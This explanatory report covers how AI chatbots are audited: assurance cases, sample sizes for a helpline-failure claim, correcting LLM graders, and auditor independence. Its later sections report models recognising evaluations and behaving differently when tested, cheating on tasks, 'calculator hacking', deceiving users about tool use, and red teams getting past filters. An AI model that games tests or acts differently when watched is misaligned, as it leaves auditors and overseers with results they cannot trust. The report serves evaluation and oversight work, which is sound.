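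An assurance case can also require more than staying within a limit. In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues divide the argument for an AI component into two main claims: that it meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence, and that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The second claim has no counterpart in materiality. A chatbot that fails 0.9% of the time would satisfy the first claim but not the second if a cheap change to the filter would reduce failures to 0.1%.

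A negative finding works like a defeater. If no reply contained the number during the three days without a filter, and conversations were spread evenly over the 90 days, at least 3.3% of replies failed, well above the limit. The company might answer that a backup filter was running, just as a case's author might answer a defeater. But some defeaters challenge the reasoning, such as a reviewer's objection that the test messages were much blunter than real ones. This objection doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot broke any criterion, and an auditor with a fixed checklist may have nowhere to record it.

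Finally, the auditor's opinion corresponds to the top claim of an assurance case, which is the case's conclusion. The developer usually writes the top claim, while the opinion comes from an independent auditor and has a level of assurance. The opinion can be about either the chatbot or the company's statement. If the company admits in its statement that it missed its 99% target, the statement is accurate, but under the IAASB's rules the auditor normally still gives a qualified or adverse conclusion about the chatbot.

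### Where the correspondence breaks

The first difference between an audit and an assurance case is who has to defend the criteria. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated, because it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high risk. Others replied that it was fair, because a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

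Both can be right. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend (60%) | 20, of whom 12 reoffend (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend (20%) | 80, of whom 16 reoffend (20%) |
| Wrongly labelled high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

COMPAS passes if the criterion is that a label must mean the same thing in both groups, but it fails badly if innocent people must be equally likely to get the wrong label. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same records. In an assurance case for fairness, the developer would have to argue for its choice of measure. According to Kaas and colleagues, the company behind COMPAS has not made public its reasons for that choice.

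A second difference is that most of an auditor's reasoning stays private in the working papers, while readers usually get the opinion and a summary of the work. Assurance cases can be confidential too, but a reviewer who obtains one can point to the exact step that seems wrong. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to explain in the report their reasoning for each conclusion, which would reduce this difference.

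Reasonable assurance is also not a probability. The IAASB states that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be quantified, and that assessing the risks is a matter of professional judgement. It is tempting to put "reasonable assurance" into an assurance case as "95% confidence", but the two measure different things. If a tester sends 299 randomly chosen messages and sees no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 tests only about 5% of the time:

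0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

This figure accounts only for sampling error. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance also has to judge whether the messages were realistic, whether the graders were competent and whether the company tested the right version, and nobody has a good way to express those judgements as a percentage.

The most important mismatch is that an audit may assess a company's processes, while an assurance case makes a claim about its product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still deploy a biased hiring tool, as Brown notes. An assurance case needs a warrant to get from "the company tests every release" to "the releases are safe", such as "releases that pass these tests rarely cause harm", and that warrant needs its own evidence. If 6 of the last 20 releases passed the tests and then failed seriously in use, the certificate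 could be entirely correct and still be poor evidence of safety.

### The ExamAI proposal

The German research project ExamAI encountered this problem in factories and proposed basing audits of AI in machines on assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the proposal.

Under traditional safety standards for machines, engineers judge how dangerous a failure would be, assign a "safety integrity level", and look up the development methods that level requires. An auditor can check that they used those methods. But according to Adler and Klaes, the standards leave implicit the argument for why these methods make the machine safe. That argument may rest on the assumption that safety functions are simple, like an emergency stop. The assumption is false for a mobile robot that steers around people, and an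 auditor could check every required document without noticing.

Adler and Klaes doubt that adding tables of methods for AI to the standards would work. The standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults, so they don't specify how effective the methods for software must be. The targets would also be very hard for AI to meet. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of machine-learning models on common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000. Even a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 would fail ten times as often as the loosest target at that level allows.

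They propose that the developer instead argue for the particular machine. The developer would first show that ordinary software could hardly do the job, and then that other parts of the machine limit the harm from a model's errors. For each model, the developer would make the two claims from Kläs and colleagues. An auditor would review the whole argument.

The project discussed the idea at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers, standards bodies and others. One difficulty was that nobody had objective criteria for accepting an assurance case, so two auditors could disagree about the same one. Suppliers might also refuse to reveal trade secrets, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science. The project recommended spaces for trying out the approach, support for writing standards, and a change of culture in which safety engineers rely less on checklists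 and AI researchers work more rigorously.

Adler and Klaes argue convincingly that the old tables don't fit AI. Their evidence that assurance cases would work better is weaker, consisting mostly of expert opinion and the use of such cases in other industries. A more convincing test would be to have two teams audit the same robot, one with a checklist and one with an assurance case, and compare the faults they find.

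### Three ways to combine them

In the most common combination, the developer writes an assurance case and an auditor reviews it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this arrangement, though it also allows the reviewer to be internal. Assessors under UL 4600 work in much the same way. The advantage is that the developer, who knows the system best, has to explain it, so the auditor can concentrate on the weakest steps. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all of a safety case at their second assurance level, and every material part at the third.

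This combination typically fails when the auditor accepts the developer's framing. An auditor who carefully checks every listed hazard can still miss one that nobody listed. METR avoided this mistake when it noticed the gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research. Reviewers should also give separate verdicts on the evidence and the conclusion, as METR did.

An auditor can also write an assurance case for the opinion itself. The top claim might be "our work is enough to support a positive opinion on the helpline assertion", with sub-claims about the sample, the grading and the auditor's access. The auditor can do this even if the company never wrote a case. Writing it can reveal a gap in the work before the auditor signs, and it would help meet Brundage and colleagues' requirement that another auditor be able to reproduce the work.

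An auditor may form the opinion first and then write a case to justify it. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues suggest pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and standards for success before they see the results. For some engagements, the IAASB's rules also provide for a quality reviewer, who evaluates the team's main judgements before the report is final. Both safeguards make the audit more expensive, and a client who only wants a signature may be reluctant to pay for them.

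The third combination uses an audit report or certificate as evidence inside a larger assurance case. A hospital that offers the chatbot to patients might write a case with the sub-claim "the supplier tests every change to the crisis filter" and attach the supplier's SOC 2 report. The hospital would struggle to check that claim itself, and one audit can serve hundreds of customers.

This saves a lot of work, but it's easy to use the certificate to support claims it doesn't cover. The hospital might use it to support the claim that the chatbot's replies are safe, or fail to notice that it covers a different product or an earlier year. Certificates also rarely list the conditions they depend on. Adler and Klaes describe a better method for parts of a machine, in which each supplier's assurance case states what the part guarantees and under which assumptions. For instance, an infrared camera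 may reliably detect workers only if their clothing lets enough body heat through. Anyone running a factory where people wear insulated suits would then know that the guarantee doesn't apply.

Auditors have rules for relying on each other's work that people who write assurance cases could borrow. The IAASB's standard requires an auditor who uses another auditor's work to decide whether it is adequate. The auditor may consider the other's independence, competence and supervision, and may also go back to the evidence behind the other's conclusion, which a hospital with only a certificate can't do. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case" that combines many such inputs into one account of a company's risk, but this is still only an idea.

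### A third-party framework and its first tests

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) try to assess process and product together. They call this "assurance" and reserve "audit" for more punitive checks, mostly of results after deployment. As the IAASB and ISO use the terms, though, their method is much closer to an audit than to an assurance case, because the assessor compares the system with a set of best practices and nobody has to argue for a top claim.

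The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The questions cover the system's whole life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. For each topic, the assessor grades the process and the outcome separately, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A team could therefore get a high grade for planning its tests carefully but a low one for the results. Another possible overall grade is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which is better than disclosing this only in a footnote.

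Members of the research team tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had already shut the tool down. Management had wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible, and one designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, which was still being tested, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, and one user complained of having no way to find out how the tool affected the people it was meant to help.

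They also interviewed six experts in AI auditing, assurance or governance, who mostly found the method complete and usable after a ten-minute presentation. But one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Another thought the method was less applicable to general-purpose AI, which would include most chatbots.

The results suggest that interviews can reveal problems that a test of the model would miss. They don't show much about the method's main claimed advantage, because Kim and colleagues tested only the process half and collected no information on outcomes, such as the data or the models' performance. They also used interviews about the document tool to design the grading scheme and then applied the scheme to the same tool, so finding problems there was not a very demanding test. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory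 and say that a proper test would follow organisations over several years. PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance, sponsors a centre that paid for part of the research.

### Fixed criteria or argued cases?

Supporters of fixed criteria can argue that they cost less to apply and make systems easier to compare. Adler and Klaes favour assurance cases but concede that checklists need less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper. If every company has to report the same helpline rate on the same test messages, a school can quickly compare five chatbots. Five assurance cases might define success differently, and the school would need an expert to read them. Fixed criteria also make it easier to notice when an auditor is too lenient, because a second auditor should get roughly the same result.

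Auditors can't apply criteria that don't exist yet. Brown, whose firm BABL AI trains AI auditors, reports that firms auditing under the EU's Digital Services Act largely had to develop their own criteria for how the algorithms behaved. A checklist used on a new kind of system may consist mainly of questions about older systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that safety cases spread partly because people see them as more comprehensive and flexible than traditional methods.

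This flexibility also benefits the auditee, which chooses the top claim, the hazards and the comparison. A company could write a persuasive case that its chatbot handles self-harm better than a search engine does, when the more important question is whether the chatbot handles it well enough.

This is a serious objection to assurance cases, but it also applies to many audits, because companies often write the benchmarks. An assurance case at least makes the company's choices explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them.

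Adler and Klaes mention a compromise that seems better than either extreme. A law could fix the first steps of the argument and require companies to prove the resulting high-level claims. For example, a regulator might require every chatbot to give a working helpline number in at least 99% of relevant conversations, in each language the company offers. Each company would then argue in its own way that its chatbot does so, and an auditor would review the argument. Buyers could compare companies on the same claim, and a company with an unusual design would not have to follow a checklist written for a different one. Auditors would still need to agree on how strong an argument must be. They could start by publishing the arguments they accepted and rejected, so that common arguments gradually become fixed criteria.

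## What evidence can support a claim about a chatbot?

If a regulator required a chatbot to give a working helpline number in at least 99% of conversations about self-harm, an auditor would need to estimate how often it fails. A few hundred test conversations with no recorded failures could be enough, provided the conversations resemble real ones, the graders catch any failures, and the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as it does with ordinary users. The last condition has become much harder to rely on because leading models can often detect tests.

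### Eight kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show about the helpline | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests (fixed messages sent to every version) | Whether a new version does better or worse than the last | How it handles messages that nobody wrote down |
| Simulated users (a language model plays a distressed person) | What happens over dozens of turns | Whether real people write like that |
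| Red-teaming | That a particular failure is possible | How often it happens |
| Samples of real conversations | How often the chatbot failed in use | How a version that nobody has used yet will behave |
| Complaints and incident records | Harms that the testers didn't think of | The failure rate |
| Configuration records | Which model and filter settings were live, and when | Whether those settings work |
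| Staff interviews | How people make decisions and where they depart from policy | Whether their account is accurate |
| Model internals | Whether a model treats a conversation as a test without writing so | How the whole product behaves, since filters sit outside the model |

If a red team gets past the helpline filter in 12 of 400 attempts, that doesn't mean the filter fails 3% of the time in normal use, because the testers chose messages they expected to work. But a single success is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past the filter.

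Complaints understate failures, because someone who should have received a helpline number usually doesn't know that it was missing. Few complaints are therefore poor evidence that the chatbot works.

Real conversations seem like the best evidence, but relevant ones are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, an auditor would have to draw about 600,000 messages at random to get 300 relevant ones, so in practice a program has to search for them. If the company searches with the same filter that makes the chatbot show a helpline number, it will find only conversations in which the filter worked. The auditor needs another way to search, such as a second classifier, and people to read some of the conversations that neither program flagged.

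An auditor can learn from interviews which configuration records to ask for. For example, an engineer might mention that the team turns the filter off when the servers are overloaded, which a test run under light load would not reveal.

### How many clean conversations are enough?

As in the ransomware example, if the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly sampled conversations contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a chatbot with an unacceptable failure rate to have only a small chance, α, of such a clean result:

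(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The table rounds the results up to whole conversations:

| Claim about the failure rate | α | Share of failures the grader catches | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.05 | 100% | 299 |
| Below 1% | 0.125 | 100% | 207 |
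| Below 0.1% | 0.05 | 100% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.05 | 80% | 3,744 |

Supporting a claim ten times stricter takes about ten times as many conversations. The number in the last row is larger because the grader catches only 80% of failures. With that grader, a true failure rate of 0.1% is measured as 0.08%, so 0.0008 replaces 0.001 in the formula.

The second row uses the detection risk of 0.125 from the earlier example of an EU audit. That saves 92 conversations, but it attributes the whole detection risk to bad luck in sampling. The auditor could also miss failures because the grader was careless or the messages were unrealistic, so a careful auditor would want more than 207 conversations.

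These sample sizes also assume that the test finds no failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 conversations without a failure. An auditor who wants to allow one failure needs 473 conversations for the 1% claim and has to decide this in advance. Repeating the 299-conversation test until one run has no failures would invalidate the result.

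### Why 300 conversations may really be 30

The formula assumes that each conversation is an independent sample. But testers often write a few dozen scripts and vary the wording, and the variants of one script may all succeed or fail together. Suppose an auditor grades 300 conversations, made from 30 scripts with ten variants each. In the extreme case, 1% of possible scripts always fail and the rest never do. The chance of seeing no failures is then 0.99³⁰, or 74%, but an auditor who treats the conversations as independent might believe it is below 5%.

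Testing on unrepresentative conversations is a worse problem than testing on too few, because enlarging the sample doesn't make it representative. Suppose the chatbot fails 0.2% of the time when people mention suicide bluntly and 5% of the time when they only hint at it. If half of real users hint, the overall failure rate is 2.6%. An auditor who sends 299 blunt messages has a 55% chance of seeing no failures. Sending 3,000 blunt messages would measure the 0.2% rate more precisely but still wouldn't test how the chatbot responds to hints.

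Auditors can address this by sampling separately from each group that might behave differently, such as teenagers, speakers of each language, and people who hint. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate in each of ten groups takes 2,990 conversations without a failure. Many auditors will have to make a weaker claim about each group or cover fewer groups.

### When a language model does the grading

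People can't read thousands of conversations cheaply, so testers often have a language model grade them. A grader can make two kinds of mistake, passing bad replies and failing good ones, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these mistakes distort its score. Let s be the share of good replies that the grader passes and c the share of bad replies that it catches. If the chatbot's true pass rate is θ, the grader will on average report:

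raw pass rate = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Rearranging this gives a correction:

θ = (raw pass rate + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Suppose the chatbot gives the helpline number in 99% of conversations, and the grader passes 98% of good replies and fails 80% of bad ones. The raw pass rate is then 97.2%, which is below the 99% target even though the chatbot meets it. Correcting for the grader's errors gives 99%.

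To estimate s and c, the auditor needs a calibration set, a sample of conversations that people and the grader have both labelled. The set has to contain enough bad replies. If the chatbot rarely fails, the auditor may have to collect these from older versions or red-teaming.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous replies. GPT-4.1-mini graded pairs of replies from six models, and the users' choices were treated as correct. The researchers calibrated on a tenth of the pairs and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits. The raw scores were noticeably off for all six models, while the corrected scores were close to the users' choices on average. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

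However, those intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is far too wide to support a claim about a 1% failure rate. None of the seven graders compared on this benchmark would have beaten a direct estimate of the win rate from the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat the direct estimate.

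The correction is especially unreliable when failures are rare. If the auditor in the helpline example believes that the grader passes 97% of good replies when it passes 98%, the corrected pass rate comes out slightly above 100%. Even with 1,000 human-labelled good replies, the estimate of how often the grader passes good replies is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. When failures are rare, it seems better to have people read every conversation that the grader fails (about 56 of 2,000 here) and a random sample of those it passes.

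The calibration replies also have to resemble the test replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make the corrected scores unstable, and that a mismatch between calibration and test replies can introduce errors that the paper's own diagnostics wouldn't detect. For example, a grader might catch 95% of failures where the old chatbot gave no number, but only 40% of failures where the new one gives an outdated number.

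AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in tests. It compared the monitor's findings with cases people had found by hand, and reported its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

Human labels aren't perfect either. When OpenAI asked clinicians in 2025 to judge replies in mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement should be higher on a concrete criterion, such as whether the reply gives a working phone number.

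### Long conversations and sensitive topics

A test with one message per conversation takes few resources to run but can miss the most serious failures. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its example, the chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

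Laban and colleagues provided related evidence in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models and compared giving the model all the instructions at once with revealing them over several turns. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived gradually. The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less consistent from one attempt to the next. The study used tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, so it doesn't measure safety, but it is a good reason not to assume that a single-turn result will hold at turn 40.

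In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for 9,000 replies in total. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Repeating each question was useful because a chatbot may refuse once and answer the next time. But the study used single questions, and 9,000 replies to 30 questions are much weaker evidence of how a chatbot would answer a 31st than replies to 9,000 different questions would be.

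OpenAI published its own results in October 2025, after working with clinicians on ChatGPT's replies. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also reported reliability above 95% in long conversations. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the 9% failure rate isn't the rate that users experience. The company also wrote the criteria, picked the conversations and ran the grader, so the results aren't independent evidence.

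*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that starts from real conversations instead of invented ones. The OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write another. A grader counted the failures, and after the release the team compared its predictions with what happened in real use. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

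When the frequency of a disallowed type of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, mainly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", which the method predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but which occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

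An error of that size could make a failing chatbot appear to pass. If the method predicted a helpline failure rate of 0.3% against a 1% limit, and the true rate were five times as high, the chatbot would actually fail at 1.5%. The method also replays only the next reply in a conversation that the old model helped to shape, so it can't show how a new model might mislead someone over 50 turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. The data also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and people who had opted out of sharing. Some of the excluded users may be especially likely to discuss something painful.

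To test the helpline claim, an auditor could have simulated users raise self-harm at turn 1, turn 20 and turn 100, and check the results against real conversations of similar lengths. Each length needs its own sample, because 299 short conversations without a failure don't support a claim about long ones.

### When the chatbot suspects a test

Test results are weak evidence if the chatbot behaves differently in tests, and recent models often consider that they might be in one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

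Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of real conversations but never in those it identifies as likely tests, and it identifies 80% of the auditor's conversations that way. Its failure rate in the audit is then 0.4%. The auditor has a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 299 conversations, compared with about 0.2% if the chatbot identified none of them as likely tests.

A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested, and if it does, it may not act on the thought. So the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 faked its behaviour in 96% of cases.

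Research on models' ability to recognise tests is the most developed. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The scores also depended on factors unrelated to awareness. For instance, every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more lifelike than those written by others.

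It is less clear whether models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined 37 models with downloadable weights and found that recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it varied independently. In some cases, reframing harmful requests raised a model's compliance rate by up to 30 percentage points, but only 21 of 140 such effects were statistically significant.

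Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in both settings, and all six did worse in the safety tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that wrongly believes a test is about finishing the job quickly may ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

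*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a tentative experiment on the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly changed its predecessor's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, so it doesn't show how the model behaves with ordinary users, but it suggests that auditors shouldn't assume findings about last year's models apply to newer ones.

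Because the effect can go in either direction, the auditor can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. It makes more sense to measure it, for example by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in the auditor's conversations and in real ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a model called Beam and reports similar rates in most of its safety tests and in real use. The exception was tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The developer expected more mentions in those tests because the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak.

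Replaying real conversations can also provide useful evidence, because they contain few clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models' outputs mentioned testing about as rarely in their replays as in real use. Outsiders usually can't see private conversations, but OpenAI reports that replays based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, still gave informative predictions, though weaker ones.

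Neither method detects a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. According to Li and colleagues, models that don't write out their reasoning rarely mention being tested (less than 1% of the time), but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. In these cases, the auditor has to examine the model's internals or check its behaviour after release.

### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

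Auditors describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, although the boundary between the first two and the third varies. For the helpline claim, the differences look roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Messages and replies | How often the product failed on the auditor's messages on those dates | Whether other users had the same settings, and whether the chatbot recognised the test |
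| Grey-box | Also filter settings, logs, written reasoning and versions without safeguards | Which safeguard supplied the number, and whether the tested version matched the live one | Suspicion that the model didn't write down |
| White-box | Also the weights and the activity inside the model | Whether internal signs of test awareness affect the replies | Whether the auditor has interpreted those signs correctly |

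Black-box access can be enough to refute a claim. If an auditor buys an ordinary subscription and sends 500 realistic messages, and 50 of the replies lack a helpline number, the company can't easily dismiss the result. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because the auditor doesn't know whether the company recognised the account or changed a filter the next day. With grey-box access, the auditor can check both possibilities in the logs.

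White-box access allows a more direct experiment on test awareness. The auditor records the model's internal activity during obvious tests and during real conversations, and calculates the average difference between them. The auditor then subtracts this difference from the model's activity while it answers the test messages again, a technique called steering. If the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 3%, the original test probably understated it. The auditor should also repeat the test while subtracting a random pattern of the same size, because any interference might make the model perform worse.

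Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because safety claims may soon become difficult to verify without it. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument is sound for claims that a model isn't hiding something. The argument is weaker for the helpline claim, where a log of what the chatbot told real users would usually be more useful than the model's weights because it shows how the chatbot behaved outside a test.

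Companies already look inside their models, but they don't always report what an auditor needs to know. Anthropic examined internal signals in automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43% of the audits, signs of test awareness were connected with a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. An auditor with white-box access could run the steering experiment and report the difference in behaviour.

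Even complete access to a model doesn't show an auditor what the company around it is doing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders test the final version, and recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. For the helpline, an auditor with that access could attend the meeting where engineers decide to relax the filter, instead of discovering the change in a log six months later.

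The most sensitive material for this claim is users' conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see them, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to analyse or summarise what the company can't share directly. An auditor could run a grader on the company's computers and take away only the counts. The auditor would still need to compare some of the grader's verdicts with human labels, so a few people would have to read real conversations about suicide, with names and identifying details removed.

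## Who may act as auditor, and who pays?

Under the Digital Services Act, Illinois's SB 315, ISO/IEC 42001 and the White House accord, the company chooses its own auditor and normally pays for the audit. In a randomised experiment in India, auditors hired this way often reported false results, and a different arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. The rules for AI audits include few of the changes the experiment tested.

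### The rules side by side

The certification column reflects ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific additions in ISO/IEC 42006.

| | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | Management-system certification | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The company | The company | The company | The company hires, and the accord doesn't mention payment |
| Financial independence | No conflicts of interest, and no fee that depends on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and no fee may depend on the result | The certification body must show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality | "Independent", without a definition |
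| Other work for the company | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | Not mentioned | No consultancy on management systems, and normally a two-year gap after internal audits | Not mentioned |
| Longest run with one client | Ten years | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Competence | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring experts in frontier model safety | Defined knowledge of auditing, management systems and AI | Not defined |
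| Who approves the auditor | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance | A national accreditation body, if the certificate is accredited | Nobody |

The accord is the vaguest of the four. Desai points out that two developers could both fulfil it with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. Mascellino writes that an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to receive the auditor's reports. Mascellino adds that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

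SB 315 is stricter but doesn't define "financial interest". A consultancy that earned millions by installing a developer's chatbot for other businesses would have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the developer, even if it owned no shares. The Act doesn't make clear whether that consultancy could be the auditor.

### How payment can bias an audit

A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a company from choosing a different auditor next year. Suppose an Illinois auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor an expected $2.5 million in fees:

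0.5 × 5 × $1 million = $2.5 million

A lost client is harder to replace in a small market. A firm that audits restaurants can find another restaurant, but few companies train models large enough to fall under the Illinois Act.

A company that chooses its own auditor can ask several firms for quotes and pick the one that proposes the narrowest scope, which will often be the cheapest too. Thorough firms then lose work to less thorough ones, even if the company never threatens anyone.

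The problem is worse when an auditor also sells other services to the same client. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which both audited the energy company Enron and consulted for it. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, Andersen earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other services.

Auditors are not always lenient toward the companies that pay them, since the first Digital Services Act audits contained many negative conclusions. But auditors reached those conclusions most often on concrete duties, where a failure such as a missing notice is hard to excuse. They could more easily be lenient, even unintentionally, when judging whether a company has done enough about mental health.

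### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. On paper, the rules were in some ways stricter than those for AI audits. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Even so, auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

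Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory. The other factories reported paying 24,000 on average.
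- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Re-checks at some of the other factories showed how bad the old system was. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that only 7% of readings exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors also favoured numbers just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), which looked compliant without attracting attention:

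| | Factory chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading met the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better firms. This result also counts against an idea that Duflo and colleagues take from earlier psychological research, that auditors can't be impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

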